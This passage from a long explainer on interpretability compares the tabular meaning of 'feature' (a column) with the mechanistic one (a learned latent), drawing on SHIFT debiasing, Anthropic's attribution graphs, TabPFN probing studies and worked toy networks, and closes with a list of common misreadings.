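Their method, SHIFT, finds the latents with the most effect on the classifier's accuracy, and a person reads examples of what activates each one. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 such latents in the Pythia classifier to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. In the Gemma classifier, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set the irrelevant latents to zero, then retrained the last stage of the classifier on the same biased biographies.

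The table gives accuracies on the balanced set, in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
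| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Chosen latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Chosen latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the classifiers did about as well as those trained on balanced data. For the neuron comparison, the researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they could not judge relevance by reading examples. They instead used the balanced set to pick the neurons most responsible for the reliance on gender. Even with that advantage, the result was poor because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession.

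The experiment shows that people can use latents to remove an unwanted influence without labelled examples that separate it from the intended one, but it is weaker evidence that latents were needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing just 10 latents located immediately after the token embeddings, before any further processing, gave the Pythia classifier an accuracy of 85.6% without retraining. An even simpler approach was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train a new classifier on the edited texts, using an earlier layer of the same model. This classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group.

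Gender entered this task mostly through a few recognisable tokens, so a method that used tokens as its units could have found them. The post criticises the test for this, not SHIFT, and calls for experiments on concepts that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person.

How researchers pick the latents also matters. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed latents from Gemma-2-9B to reduce its stereotypes about professions. Removing latents picked by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes without impairing the model's ability to recognise names. For education bias, picking latents by correlation worked better.

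### The capital of the state containing Dallas

An attribution method can also divide up the activity of an internal unit instead of the final output. Two companion papers from Anthropic, published in March 2025, do this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

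Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder. An SAE learns to rebuild an activation from itself, while a transcoder learns to produce the output of a feed-forward step from that step's input. Both have only a few units active at a time. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a unit can also contribute to the output of every later feed-forward step. They call these units features rather than latents because they think the word better captures the units' role in the computation. We call them latents here.

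The result for one prompt is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from one latent to another equals the source's strength multiplied by the weight connecting the two. If two sources have strengths 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, their edges are 3 and −0.5, and the receiving latent's input is 2.5. The edges add up exactly to the input because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. As a result, the graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

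Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They used an attribution graph to examine whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had only memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

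The researchers tested the graph by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on the latents that promote capital names. The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the latents that promote capital names made it give answers that were not capitals. The researchers also took the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

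Token scores could not have revealed the Texas step. "Texas" does not occur in the prompt, so it gets no score, and the scores of the other tokens do not show whether the model used it. Suppose a researcher scores just "capital" and "Dallas", and the model's score for "Austin" is 0 with both masked, 1 with only "capital" visible, 2 with only "Dallas" visible and 8 with both visible. The Shapley values are then 4.5 for "Dallas" and 3.5 for "capital". A model that had memorised the answer could produce the same four outputs, and its token scores would then be identical to those of a model that inferred Texas first. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the text would not distinguish the two models either, since a model may have memorised both answers, so testing for the intermediate step requires an intervention between the input and the output.

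Token scores have the advantage of using the actual model's outputs, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model built from the transcoder. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token for only 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back in so that the output matches exactly. The two models may still reach that output in different ways, so the researchers treat each graph as a set of hypotheses. Some of their tests are less demanding than they look, because the intervention method guarantees that certain early latents respond as the graph predicts. The researchers regard changes in the model's final answer, such as "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

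Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They also grouped latents by hand into clusters such as "Texas". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate part of this work, using the Dallas prompt as one example. It runs Gemma-2-2B with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million latents. A language model writes a few similar prompts about other places or things, so that researchers can see which latents change with the prompt. The original Dallas experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a learned feature for Texas on that prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model reasons in two steps on others.

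### The case for one theory of attribution

The same few techniques have now appeared with several different units, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these uses are related. It compares feature attribution, which scores parts of the input such as columns, pixels or tokens; data attribution, which scores training examples; and component attribution, which scores internal parts such as neurons, attention heads or circuits. Each assigns every unit a number for a given output, and Zhang and colleagues find that most methods compute this number by removing or altering units, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

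The same attribution technique can be applied to inputs, training data or a model's components. Shapley values are the clearest example. SHAP applies them to inputs, Data Shapley to training examples, and Neuron Shapley to neurons. Linear approximation is also used for all three. LIME uses it for inputs. Datamodels uses it for training data, fitting a linear model to predictions made with parts of the data missing. COAR uses it for components, estimating the effect of removing several of them by adding up a score for each. The gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used for latents belongs to the same family as the gradient methods used for pixels.

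Zhang and colleagues expect practical benefits from studying the three kinds of attribution together. All three require a lot of computation when there are many units, can give different results when rerun with another random seed, and lack an agreed test of quality, so a solution for one may help the others. Zhang and colleagues also think the three kinds complement each other. For example, input scores may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while an analysis of its components reveals neurons that encode a biased pattern.

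Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections to their position. One is that the three research areas have succeeded separately, with their own aims and standards, and that a method is easier to judge against others in its own area. For instance, a score for components can be compared with other ways of deciding which parts of a network to prune. They accept that separate development has advantages but maintain that a common view can suggest new research. Another objection, which they attribute to Saphra and Wiegreffe, is that each community gives attribution its own meaning for historical and cultural reasons. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with their position because the same technique can serve different purposes.

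They also concede that their three categories do not cover everything, and they list methods based on sparse autoencoders among the exceptions. This seems to me the most important objection. An SAE supplies the units to be scored rather than dividing an output among them, and a researcher then applies gradients or ablation to those units. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues call SAEs correlational because training one involves no intervention on the model, whereas methods for finding circuits test whether a unit affects the output. The unified account is convincing about how scores are assigned, but it explains much less about where the units come from, which is where columns and latents differ most.

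### Correct scores for the wrong units

In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the choice of units is only loosely connected to the calculation of attributions between them. They write that a researcher could build attribution graphs from ordinary neurons, or from transcoders that each cover a single layer, and leave the remaining steps unchanged. They chose cross-layer transcoders because these gave simpler and more interpretable circuits, a reason independent of the attribution formula.

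The two dictionaries from the bicycle example make the difficulty concrete. On a warm weekend day, the first has its warmth and weekend latents active, while the second has only its combined latent active. Suppose the next layer adds 100 rentals for warmth and 50 for the weekend. Setting each latent to zero in turn gives these scores:

| | Warmth | Weekend | Warm weekend day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
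| Dictionary with two latents | 100 | 50 | – | 150 |
| Dictionary with a combined latent | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Both rows are correct, and each accounts for all 150 rentals. Shapley values or gradients would give the same figures because the calculation is linear. Both dictionaries meet the requirements that scores add up and that unused units receive zero, so these requirements can't be used to choose between them. We can choose only by examining the next layer's weights, which here support the dictionary with two latents.

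The answer is harder to find in a large language model. Researchers can compare units by how well they predict the results of new interventions, how much of the output they leave to error terms, and whether a simpler unit would do as well. The profession classifier shows why the last criterion matters. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of its latents accurately enough to repair it, but a short list of pronouns and titles would also have been enough.

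## What do the two meanings look like in one model of a table?

We calculated the loan-risk model's column scores, 35 points for late payments and 25 for high debt, from its four outputs alone. Different networks can produce these same outputs, so they can have the same column scores even if their learned features differ.

### Two networks for the same loans

Network A computes

10 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 30·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

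where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with late payments and x₂ is 1 for an applicant with high debt. The network has three hidden units. Two of them copy the columns, and the last computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both problems are present and 0 otherwise. No column records that combination. (We set the weights by hand, but training could produce them.)

For an applicant with both problems, the hidden units add 20, 10 and 30 to the constant of 10. The column scores of 35 and 25 each include half of the third unit's 30.

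Network B computes

10 + 50x₁ + 10x₂ − 30·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network's last hidden unit is 1 for an applicant with late payments but no high debt. The network adds 50 points for late payments and subtracts 30 of those points if the applicant's debt is low.

| Applicant | Network A | Network B | A's last unit | B's last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments only | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 50 − 30 = 30 | 0 | 1 |
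| High debt only | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both problems | 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70 | 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks have the same outputs and column scores in every row, but the contributions of their hidden units differ. For the applicant with both problems, the hidden units contribute 20, 10 and 30 in Network A, and 50, 10 and 0 in Network B.

The networks also respond differently to an intervention that sets the last unit to zero. For an applicant with both problems, Network A's output falls from 70 to 40, while Network B's stays at 70. For an applicant with only late payments, Network A's output stays at 30, while Network B's rises to 60.

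A linear probe could read "both problems" perfectly from either network. In Network A, the last unit is 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else, so the probe can use the direction (0, 0, 1). In Network B, subtracting the last unit from the unit that copies x₁ gives the same values, so the probe can use (1, 0, −1). Someone who counts every readable direction as a learned feature would say that both networks have one for "both problems". The networks differ in which combination of columns their last ReLU computes, and neither the column scores nor the probe's accuracy shows this difference.

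### Inputs between yes and no

The two networks give the same outputs for the four possible rows, but differ on some other real-valued inputs. Suppose the lender replaces each yes/no answer with a severity between 0 and 1. For an applicant with a severity of ½ in both columns, Network A outputs 25 and Network B outputs 40. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, the scores for late payments and high debt are 10 and 5 in Network A, and 17.5 and 12.5 in Network B. A data scientist who can try intermediate values can therefore tell the networks apart without looking inside them.

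This does not always work, because two networks can agree on every input and still have different hidden units. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), we can rewrite Network A as

−20 + 50x₁ + 40x₂ + 30·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is unchanged for every pair of severities, and so are the column scores, whatever the baseline. But among the four original kinds of applicant, the last hidden unit now responds only to those with neither problem.

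### Column scores for tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are transformers that take a whole table as input. Given labelled rows, such as past loans and their outcomes, the model predicts labels for new rows without changing its parameters. The best-known is TabPFN, which its developers pretrained on many synthetic tables. Both meanings of "feature" apply to such a model because its input has named columns and its layers compute activations like those of a language model.

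SHAP and permutation importance work on these models unchanged because both methods need only predictions. Molnar discusses the computation required in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, drawing on *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) by Rundel and colleagues. Permutation importance for a table of 1,000 rows took 104 seconds on his laptop with TabICL, another model of this type, because it required 26 times as many predictions as an ordinary run.

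Another method, leave-one-covariate-out, removes a column, refits the model and measures how much worse it predicts. With a random forest, this took Molnar about ten times as long as permutation importance. With TabICL, the two methods took about the same time, because refitting TabICL only means running it on a table with one column fewer. The two methods measure different things, since permutation importance evaluates one fixed predictor and leave-one-covariate-out compares two.

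### Probing for quantities that have no column

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for intermediate results inside TabPFN v2. They made tables with columns a, b and c and the target z = a·b + c. If a model computes this target exactly, then for a row with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, and a baseline of zeros, the columns' Shapley scores are 3, 3 and 1. The product a·b, which is 6, gets no score of its own, like the 30 in Network A.

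They trained linear probes on the activations of test rows. The product became much easier to read at about layer 6, then harder to read in the last layer. The probes could already read the final answer at layer 5, although the model's output stage could not use it until about layer 8. More complex probes did worse, which they took as evidence that the model stores these quantities linearly. They concluded that TabPFN follows the order of operations, multiplying first and then adding.

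The probes do not establish that order. Because a·b = z − c, a linear probe that can read both c and the answer z can also get the product by subtraction, even if the model never computed it separately. The answer also became readable slightly before the product did. The experiment compared probes of different complexity but did not change the activations, so it cannot show whether TabPFN uses the product.

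Their other experiment concerned the coefficients α and β in z = αx + βy. When each pair of coefficients had its own table and the researchers pooled the activations from separate runs, the probes failed even on their training data. The probes succeeded when all the pairs were in one table, with an extra column indicating which pair applied. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar suspect that these probes identified each pair by a distinctive pattern in the activations instead of decoding the coefficients.

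Single neurons have also been studied as candidate features. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses emergency department data to look for neurons in TabPFN that each respond to a single diagnosis code. For each diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner ranked the neurons by how much information their activations gave about it. A neuron's surprisal for a diagnosis is −log of the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for that diagnosis is this surprisal divided by its total surprisal over all diagnoses, so a perfectly selective neuron scores 1.

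Most neurons were not selective. For each of four prediction tasks, the researchers picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best combination of the two measures, and the result for that pair was statistically significant in two tasks. When the model predicted transfer to intensive care, a neuron in layer 12 had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital conditions. When it predicted hospitalisation, a neuron in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. The columns most informative about the layer 8 neuron's activation were recent hospitalisations, oxygen saturation and an emergency severity index.

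The researchers corrected for the number of neurons and diagnoses they tested, but they acknowledge that the scores may not be independent, as their test assumes. They also compared their search with probes based on SHAP values, which found neurons that were less salient and less selective. This was expected because their search directly optimised those two measures. They did not ablate the neurons, so the study shows that the neurons are associated with diagnoses but does not show that the model relies on them.

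### Changing the computation inside TabPFN

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, combined probes with interventions on TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, using 49 classification datasets. In TabPFNv2, the average accuracy of a linear probe rose from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9 (counting from 0). At layer 9, the model's attention for each new row was concentrated on a few labelled rows. Adding up the attention those rows receive for each label gives scores that closely track TabPFNv2's predicted probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.89. When the researchers made the attention at layer 9 uniform, the model's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class.

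TabICLv2's predictions are instead close to those of a rule that averages the final activations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. Using this rule lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by about 1 percentage point and TabPFNv2's by 33 points. Using the attention vote lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by about 40 points and TabPFNv2's by 5.

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 therefore resemble Networks A and B in reaching nearly the same accuracy by different means. But models with similar accuracy can make different predictions for individual rows, so their column scores may differ. Biloš and colleagues also caution that the voting and averaging rules describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation.

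Studies disagree about when the answer becomes readable. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six models, including three versions of TabPFN, and got good predictions from early layers by training a separate output stage for each layer. Differences in probe training may explain part of the disagreement. Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on labelled rows and tested them on new rows. Balef and colleagues avoided training probes on labelled rows because the activations of those rows already contain the label. A probe that learned to read those labels would fail on new rows, even if the new rows' activations already contained a good prediction.

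Balef and colleagues also skipped, repeated and swapped layers. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one often made little difference because later layers compensated. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant in the intact model.

That caution applies to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), in which Gupta, Kumar and colleagues ablated the attention heads that move information between columns in TabPFN-2.5. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention step, and this model has three in each of its 18 layers. When the target was a·b + c, removing one head at layer 0 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the other two heads. When the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns, the same-numbered head again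 had the largest effect, 0.074, but at layer 16. With only two synthetic tasks, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the shift in depth reflects task difficulty.

They also removed the outputs of individual tokens, which they labelled a, b, c and "label". Removing the output for a changed the prediction by up to 37%, for b by up to 39%, and for c by 1%. The model is designed for tables, but its preprocessing turns the three columns into seven and groups those into tokens of up to three columns each, so a token labelled "a" may not correspond to column a alone.

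Finally, they tried to steer the model. They averaged the difference in activations between rows with multiplication and the same rows with b set to zero, then added the resulting direction to new rows at layer 0. Like random and shuffled directions, it had almost no effect. Estimates of the direction from separate samples were fairly consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. They suggest that TabPFN works out each task afresh from the labelled rows and has no fixed direction for multiplication, which would fit the failure of the coefficient probes across separate tables. But the product a·b is positive in some rows and negative in others, with an average of zero, so adding the same vector to every row may be a poor way to restore it. They describe the result as preliminary.

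### An internal intervention measured column by column

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, come closest to connecting column scores with the model's internal computation. They first tested TabPFN v2 using only its inputs and outputs. To each of 42 real datasets, they added seven irrelevant columns for every original one, using shuffled copies of real columns. The median R², a measure of how well the model predicts the target, fell by only 0.0014, compared with 0.0713 for TabDPT, which represents each row as a single token. Shuffling one irrelevant column in the new rows also changed TabDPT's predictions more than TabPFN's in all 42 datasets. This test is similar to permutation importance, but it measures changes in predictions instead of errors.

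They then intervened inside TabPFN v2, without retraining it, on 128 synthetic tasks. Each task had ten columns, only one of which affected the target. Each token in this model holds a pair of columns. Working on one layer at a time, they weakened by 10% the information that one pair sent to the others through attention, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured how this changed the slope of the prediction with respect to each column.

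Weakening the pair that contained the relevant column mostly changed that pair's slopes. In the last layer, its effect on them was 2.3 times that of an irrelevant pair, relative to how strongly each column was associated with the target. A general disturbance of the model would have affected the irrelevant pairs similarly, so they serve as a control. The experiment indicates that TabPFN v2 has separate internal routes for different pairs of columns, but Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have found where the model decides which columns are relevant.

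A SHAP explanation of the same model could show that the prediction depends on a column, but not which layer or attention step carries the information. Zhao and colleagues call attribution and mechanism "related but distinct". Their extreme example is ExplainerPFN, which estimates Shapley-style column scores from the data without access to the model being explained.

### How these studies use "feature"

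All the studies use "feature" to mean a column, probably because tables are the models' inputs. Some also use it to mean something the models compute or a property of the input.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Meaning of "feature" |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Sethi and Kumar | Activations, using probes | Column |
| Gupta, Kumar and colleagues | Attention heads and tokens | Column; a "feature block" is a token made from several columns |
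| Zhao and colleagues | Information passed between pairs of columns | Column |
| Biloš and colleagues | Activations and attention between rows | Usually column; "final-layer features" are activations |
| Knauer and Rodner | Single neurons | Column in "input features"; property of the input in "high-level features" |
| Balef and colleagues | Whole layers | Column in "attention between features"; internal representation when layers add "new features" |

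Molnar uses "feature" to mean a column, as do Rundel and colleagues. The table also shows that a paper can study a network's internal computation and still use "feature" only for its inputs, so a reader can't tell from the method alone which meaning applies.

### Sparse autoencoders for tables

A search in October 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of TabPFN, TabICL or a similar general-purpose tabular model. The closest case is XNNTab, introduced in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*. XNNTab predicts from the latents of a sparse autoencoder built into the network, so it does not show what latents a researcher would find in an existing model such as TabPFN.

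In related work on medical data, *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applies SAEs to a transformer trained on sequences of events from patients' health records, rather than on whole tables. *Glyph* (2026) applies them to embeddings from clinical foundation models and combines latents for medical images, written reports and laboratory data. *Glyph* would be a partial exception if a tabular foundation model produced the laboratory embeddings.

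The gap may exist partly because SAEs require substantial computational resources, as noted in *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring how neurons respond to predefined concepts. The TabPFN results suggest another difficulty. If the model represents the same relationship differently for each table, a latent found with loan data might mean something else when the model receives bicycle rental data. Researchers could test this by training one SAE on activations from many tables and checking whether the labels for its latents still hold on tables it has not seen.

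## Which mistakes follow from treating the two as one idea?

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that tests whether people confuse the two meanings of "feature". The seven mistakes below are therefore inferred from the definitions and from teaching materials, and nobody knows how common they are. Studies of how people misread explanations of tabular models do show that many people have trouble with column scores even when no second meaning is involved.

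### What studies of students and practitioners found

*Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2022) describes an online course at the University of Edinburgh. In one assignment, students trained a model to predict school pupils' grades and explained it with SHAP. The 19 students whose work the researchers examined could run the code, but did worse at comparing the importance of columns or explaining what a SHAP graph meant. One of the course's discussion questions asks what a SHAP value of −1.5 means. The answer depends on the baseline and the units of the model's output, which can't be worked out from the number alone. The evidence is thin, because every student passed with at least six of the eight questions right, and the researchers did not analyse the answers systematically.

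Experienced data scientists also misread explanation charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. The model being explained used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About half of those surveyed saw SHAP charts, and the others saw charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

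Much less is known about how people read mechanistic results. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that almost all the evidence on how people use interpretability tools comes from other methods, mainly those that score inputs. They gave 61 people with no formal background in AI either their own tool for examining a language model's activations or an existing interactive tutorial. The test afterwards did not show which group had learned more, and it covered how language models produce text, not what a feature is.

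"Feature" is also ambiguous within mechanistic interpretability, as *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes. It can mean a direction or the property that the direction stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the direction a *vehicle* and the property its *content*. Several of the mistakes below involve assuming that a direction's content is as easy to find out as the meaning of a column in a table.

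### Mistake 1: a network has a known, fixed number of features

The number of features in a language model can't be looked up, because a layer's width is its number of neurons and the researcher chooses the size of a dictionary. A student may expect to find the number because the features of a table are its columns, which anyone can count.

Even the small loan model called Network A could be said to have two, three or seven features, depending on what the word means. It has two columns and three hidden units, and a linear probe can read seven yes/no properties from those units, not counting opposites such as "no late payments". The seven are late payments, high debt, both problems, at least one, exactly one, late payments only and high debt only. For example, "exactly one" is x₁ + x₂ − 2u, where u is the unit that is active when both problems are present.

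Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always a single right number of features in a network. They point out that researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without having to decide which is the real division of an animal. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it helps them predict and change the network's behaviour for a given purpose. Other researchers, including Bereska and Gavves, write as if true features exist and better methods might recover them. Whichever view is right, nobody can currently state a network's true number of features. An accurate report would give the number of columns in the table, or the number of latents in a particular dictionary trained on a particular layer.

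### Mistake 2: a latent's label defines it, as a column's name does

A column's heading can be vague or wrong, but a data scientist can usually find out what people decided to record in that column. A latent's label is only a hypothesis, because nobody decided what the latent would represent. For example, the latent labelled "coffee" also responded to "coffin".

A label can fit every example a researcher checks and still be wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a latent that is active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge may stand for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. Suppose a dataset has 10 texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and the latent is active on all 10 and on 30 texts about other bridges. A researcher who checked only those 10 would find no errors, although the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is wrong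 for three quarters of the texts that activate the latent.

People rely heavily on names even when they read explanations of tables. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that predicted house prices. In a trial run, participants tended to go by their own ideas about a heading such as "crime rate" instead of the explanation, so the researchers renamed the five columns F1 to F5.

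Kaur and colleagues instead showed 97 of the people they surveyed charts that attached the wrong column names to the scores, so the columns that mattered least seemed to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use. One of them wrote that it made sense for the model to predict a high income for a married person with a college education.

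Someone who reads columns this way will probably read latents the same way, and is less likely to be corrected because latents have no codebook. It is safer to identify a latent by its number and dictionary, and to present the label as a description that has passed or failed certain tests.

### Mistake 3: a strongly active latent is an important one

SHAP charts usually sort columns by score, with the most important at the top. Tools for examining latents often sort them by activation, and because the two lists look alike, a reader can mistake the most active latent for the most important one. But an activation corresponds to the value in a column, not to its score. An income of 40,000 is a larger value than 3 late payments, but that doesn't make income the more important column.

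For an applicant with both problems, all three hidden units of Network A have an activation of 1, yet they contribute 20, 10 and 30 points. The size of an activation can also be arbitrary. If we multiply everything that enters the last unit by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1,000, its activation rises to 1,000 but its contribution stays at 30 points. Sparse autoencoders limit this rescaling by fixing the length of each latent's direction, but later layers may still respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

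Lincroft and colleagues describe the underlying distinction as one between what a model represents and what it uses. Their tool includes the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens closest to it. In their example, Llama 3.1 70B is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the activation for "Tower" is closest to "France", and "Paris" comes third. When they copied that activation into the same layer while the model processed "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the top token on the list was a poor guide to the activation's effect. This result covers one layer and one position in one pair of prompts, and a general claim would require testing many more.

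The closest thing to direct evidence of this mistake comes from an early trial of the same tool with ten philosophy students. An instructor introduced both reading an activation and changing it, but several students did not remember the difference afterwards.

Some philosophers would not call a latent a representation until researchers had shown its effect. According to "Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models", Yetman and Williams require a latent to play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and to help explain why the model succeeds at its task. For most practical purposes, it is enough to report the activation and the effect separately, as in "the latent had a strength of 8, and setting it to zero lowered the output by 0.2".

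### Mistake 4: token scores show which concepts the model used

With a table, a high score for the income column is fairly good evidence that the model's output depends on recorded income. A student may mistakenly expect a high score for a word to identify a concept in the same way. A word can suggest several concepts, and a model may use any of them. Suppose that hiding the word "Morehouse", the name of a historically Black college in Atlanta, lowers a hiring model's rating of a candidate by 5 points. The word's score would be 5 whether the model had responded to race, to the city or to the college's reputation.

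Several words can also share the credit for one concept. Suppose a model adds a single 6 points if a biography contains one or more of "she", "her" and "Mrs", and 4 points if it contains "engineer". If all four words appear, each gendered word gets a Shapley score of 2 and "engineer" gets 4. "Engineer" ranks first, although gender contributed 6 points in total. The input may also contain no word for a concept, as with Texas in the Dallas prompt.

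Lincroft and colleagues cite research on a similar error with images, in which people assumed that a highlighted region had caused a prediction when the model did not rely on it. A token score supports only a statement about the token, such as "hiding this word lowered the rating by 5 points". Finding the concept takes further tests, for example replacing the college with another in the same city.

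### Mistake 5: latent activations add up to the output, as SHAP values do

The loan applicant's SHAP values, 35 and 25, and the baseline of 10 add up to the model's output, 70. A sparse autoencoder also produces a sum, but as Ronge and colleagues note, that sum only approximates the activation at one layer. The rest of the model still has to turn that activation into an output, so it is a mistake to assume that the latents' strengths add up to the output.

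Suppose a layer has two neurons and two latents are active. Latent P has direction (1, 0) and strength 2. Latent Q has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Together they give (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4). The true activation is (5.2, 3.9), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.1). If the rest of the model computes 3·ReLU(h₁ − h₂), the output is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. The strengths add to 7, which is neither the output nor the activation.

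The effects of removing the latents do not add up either. In each row of the table, the error stays in place.

| Latents kept | Activation | Output | Change from 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (5.2, 3.9) | 3.9 | – |
| Q only | (3.2, 3.9) | 0 | −3.9 |
| P only | (2.2, −0.1) | 6.9 | +3.0 |
| Neither | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The two separate changes add up to a drop of 0.9, but removing both latents lowers the output by 3.0. A researcher who wants scores that add up can treat P and Q as the players in Shapley's game. Their scores are then 4.95 and −1.95. These add up to the 3.0 points above the baseline of 0.9 because of how the attribution method works, not because of a property of the latents.

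### Mistake 6: deleting a column deletes the learned feature

A lender who deletes the gender column from a table may believe that the model can no longer use gender. The same reasoning leads employers to remove names from job applications. It fails when the remaining data contain proxies, which are columns or words that correlate with the missing attribute. For example, a person's district, school and first name can all be proxies for race.

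Suppose a lender has 100 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and its staff approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict approval from each applicant's district alone. In the north, 80 applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B. In the south, the numbers are reversed. If approvals depended only on group, the approval rate was 64% in the north and 46% in the south, and the model learns these two rates. Its average predicted chance of approval is then 60.4% for group A and 49.6% for group B.

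More proxies restore more of the original gap. If the table has three yes/no columns that each indicate the right group for 80% of applicants, and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right for 89.6%.

| What the model goes by | Average rating, group A | Average rating, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group column | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| One proxy | 60.4 | 49.6 | 10.8 |
| The majority of three proxies | 64.4 | 45.6 | 18.8 |

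A network can easily represent this majority. If s is the number of columns that point to group A, then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is 1 when s is two or three and 0 otherwise. Training favors something like this because the past approvals depended on group. The result would be a learned feature that matches the deleted column better than any remaining column does.

A chart of column scores would not show the problem. In the model with one proxy, the average rating is 55, so an applicant from the north receives a score of +9 for district. Group has no score because it is not an input to the model, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the ratings are unrelated to group. To find the 10.8-point gap, the lender has to know each applicant's group, so it may need to keep a record of that attribute for testing even if the model never receives it.

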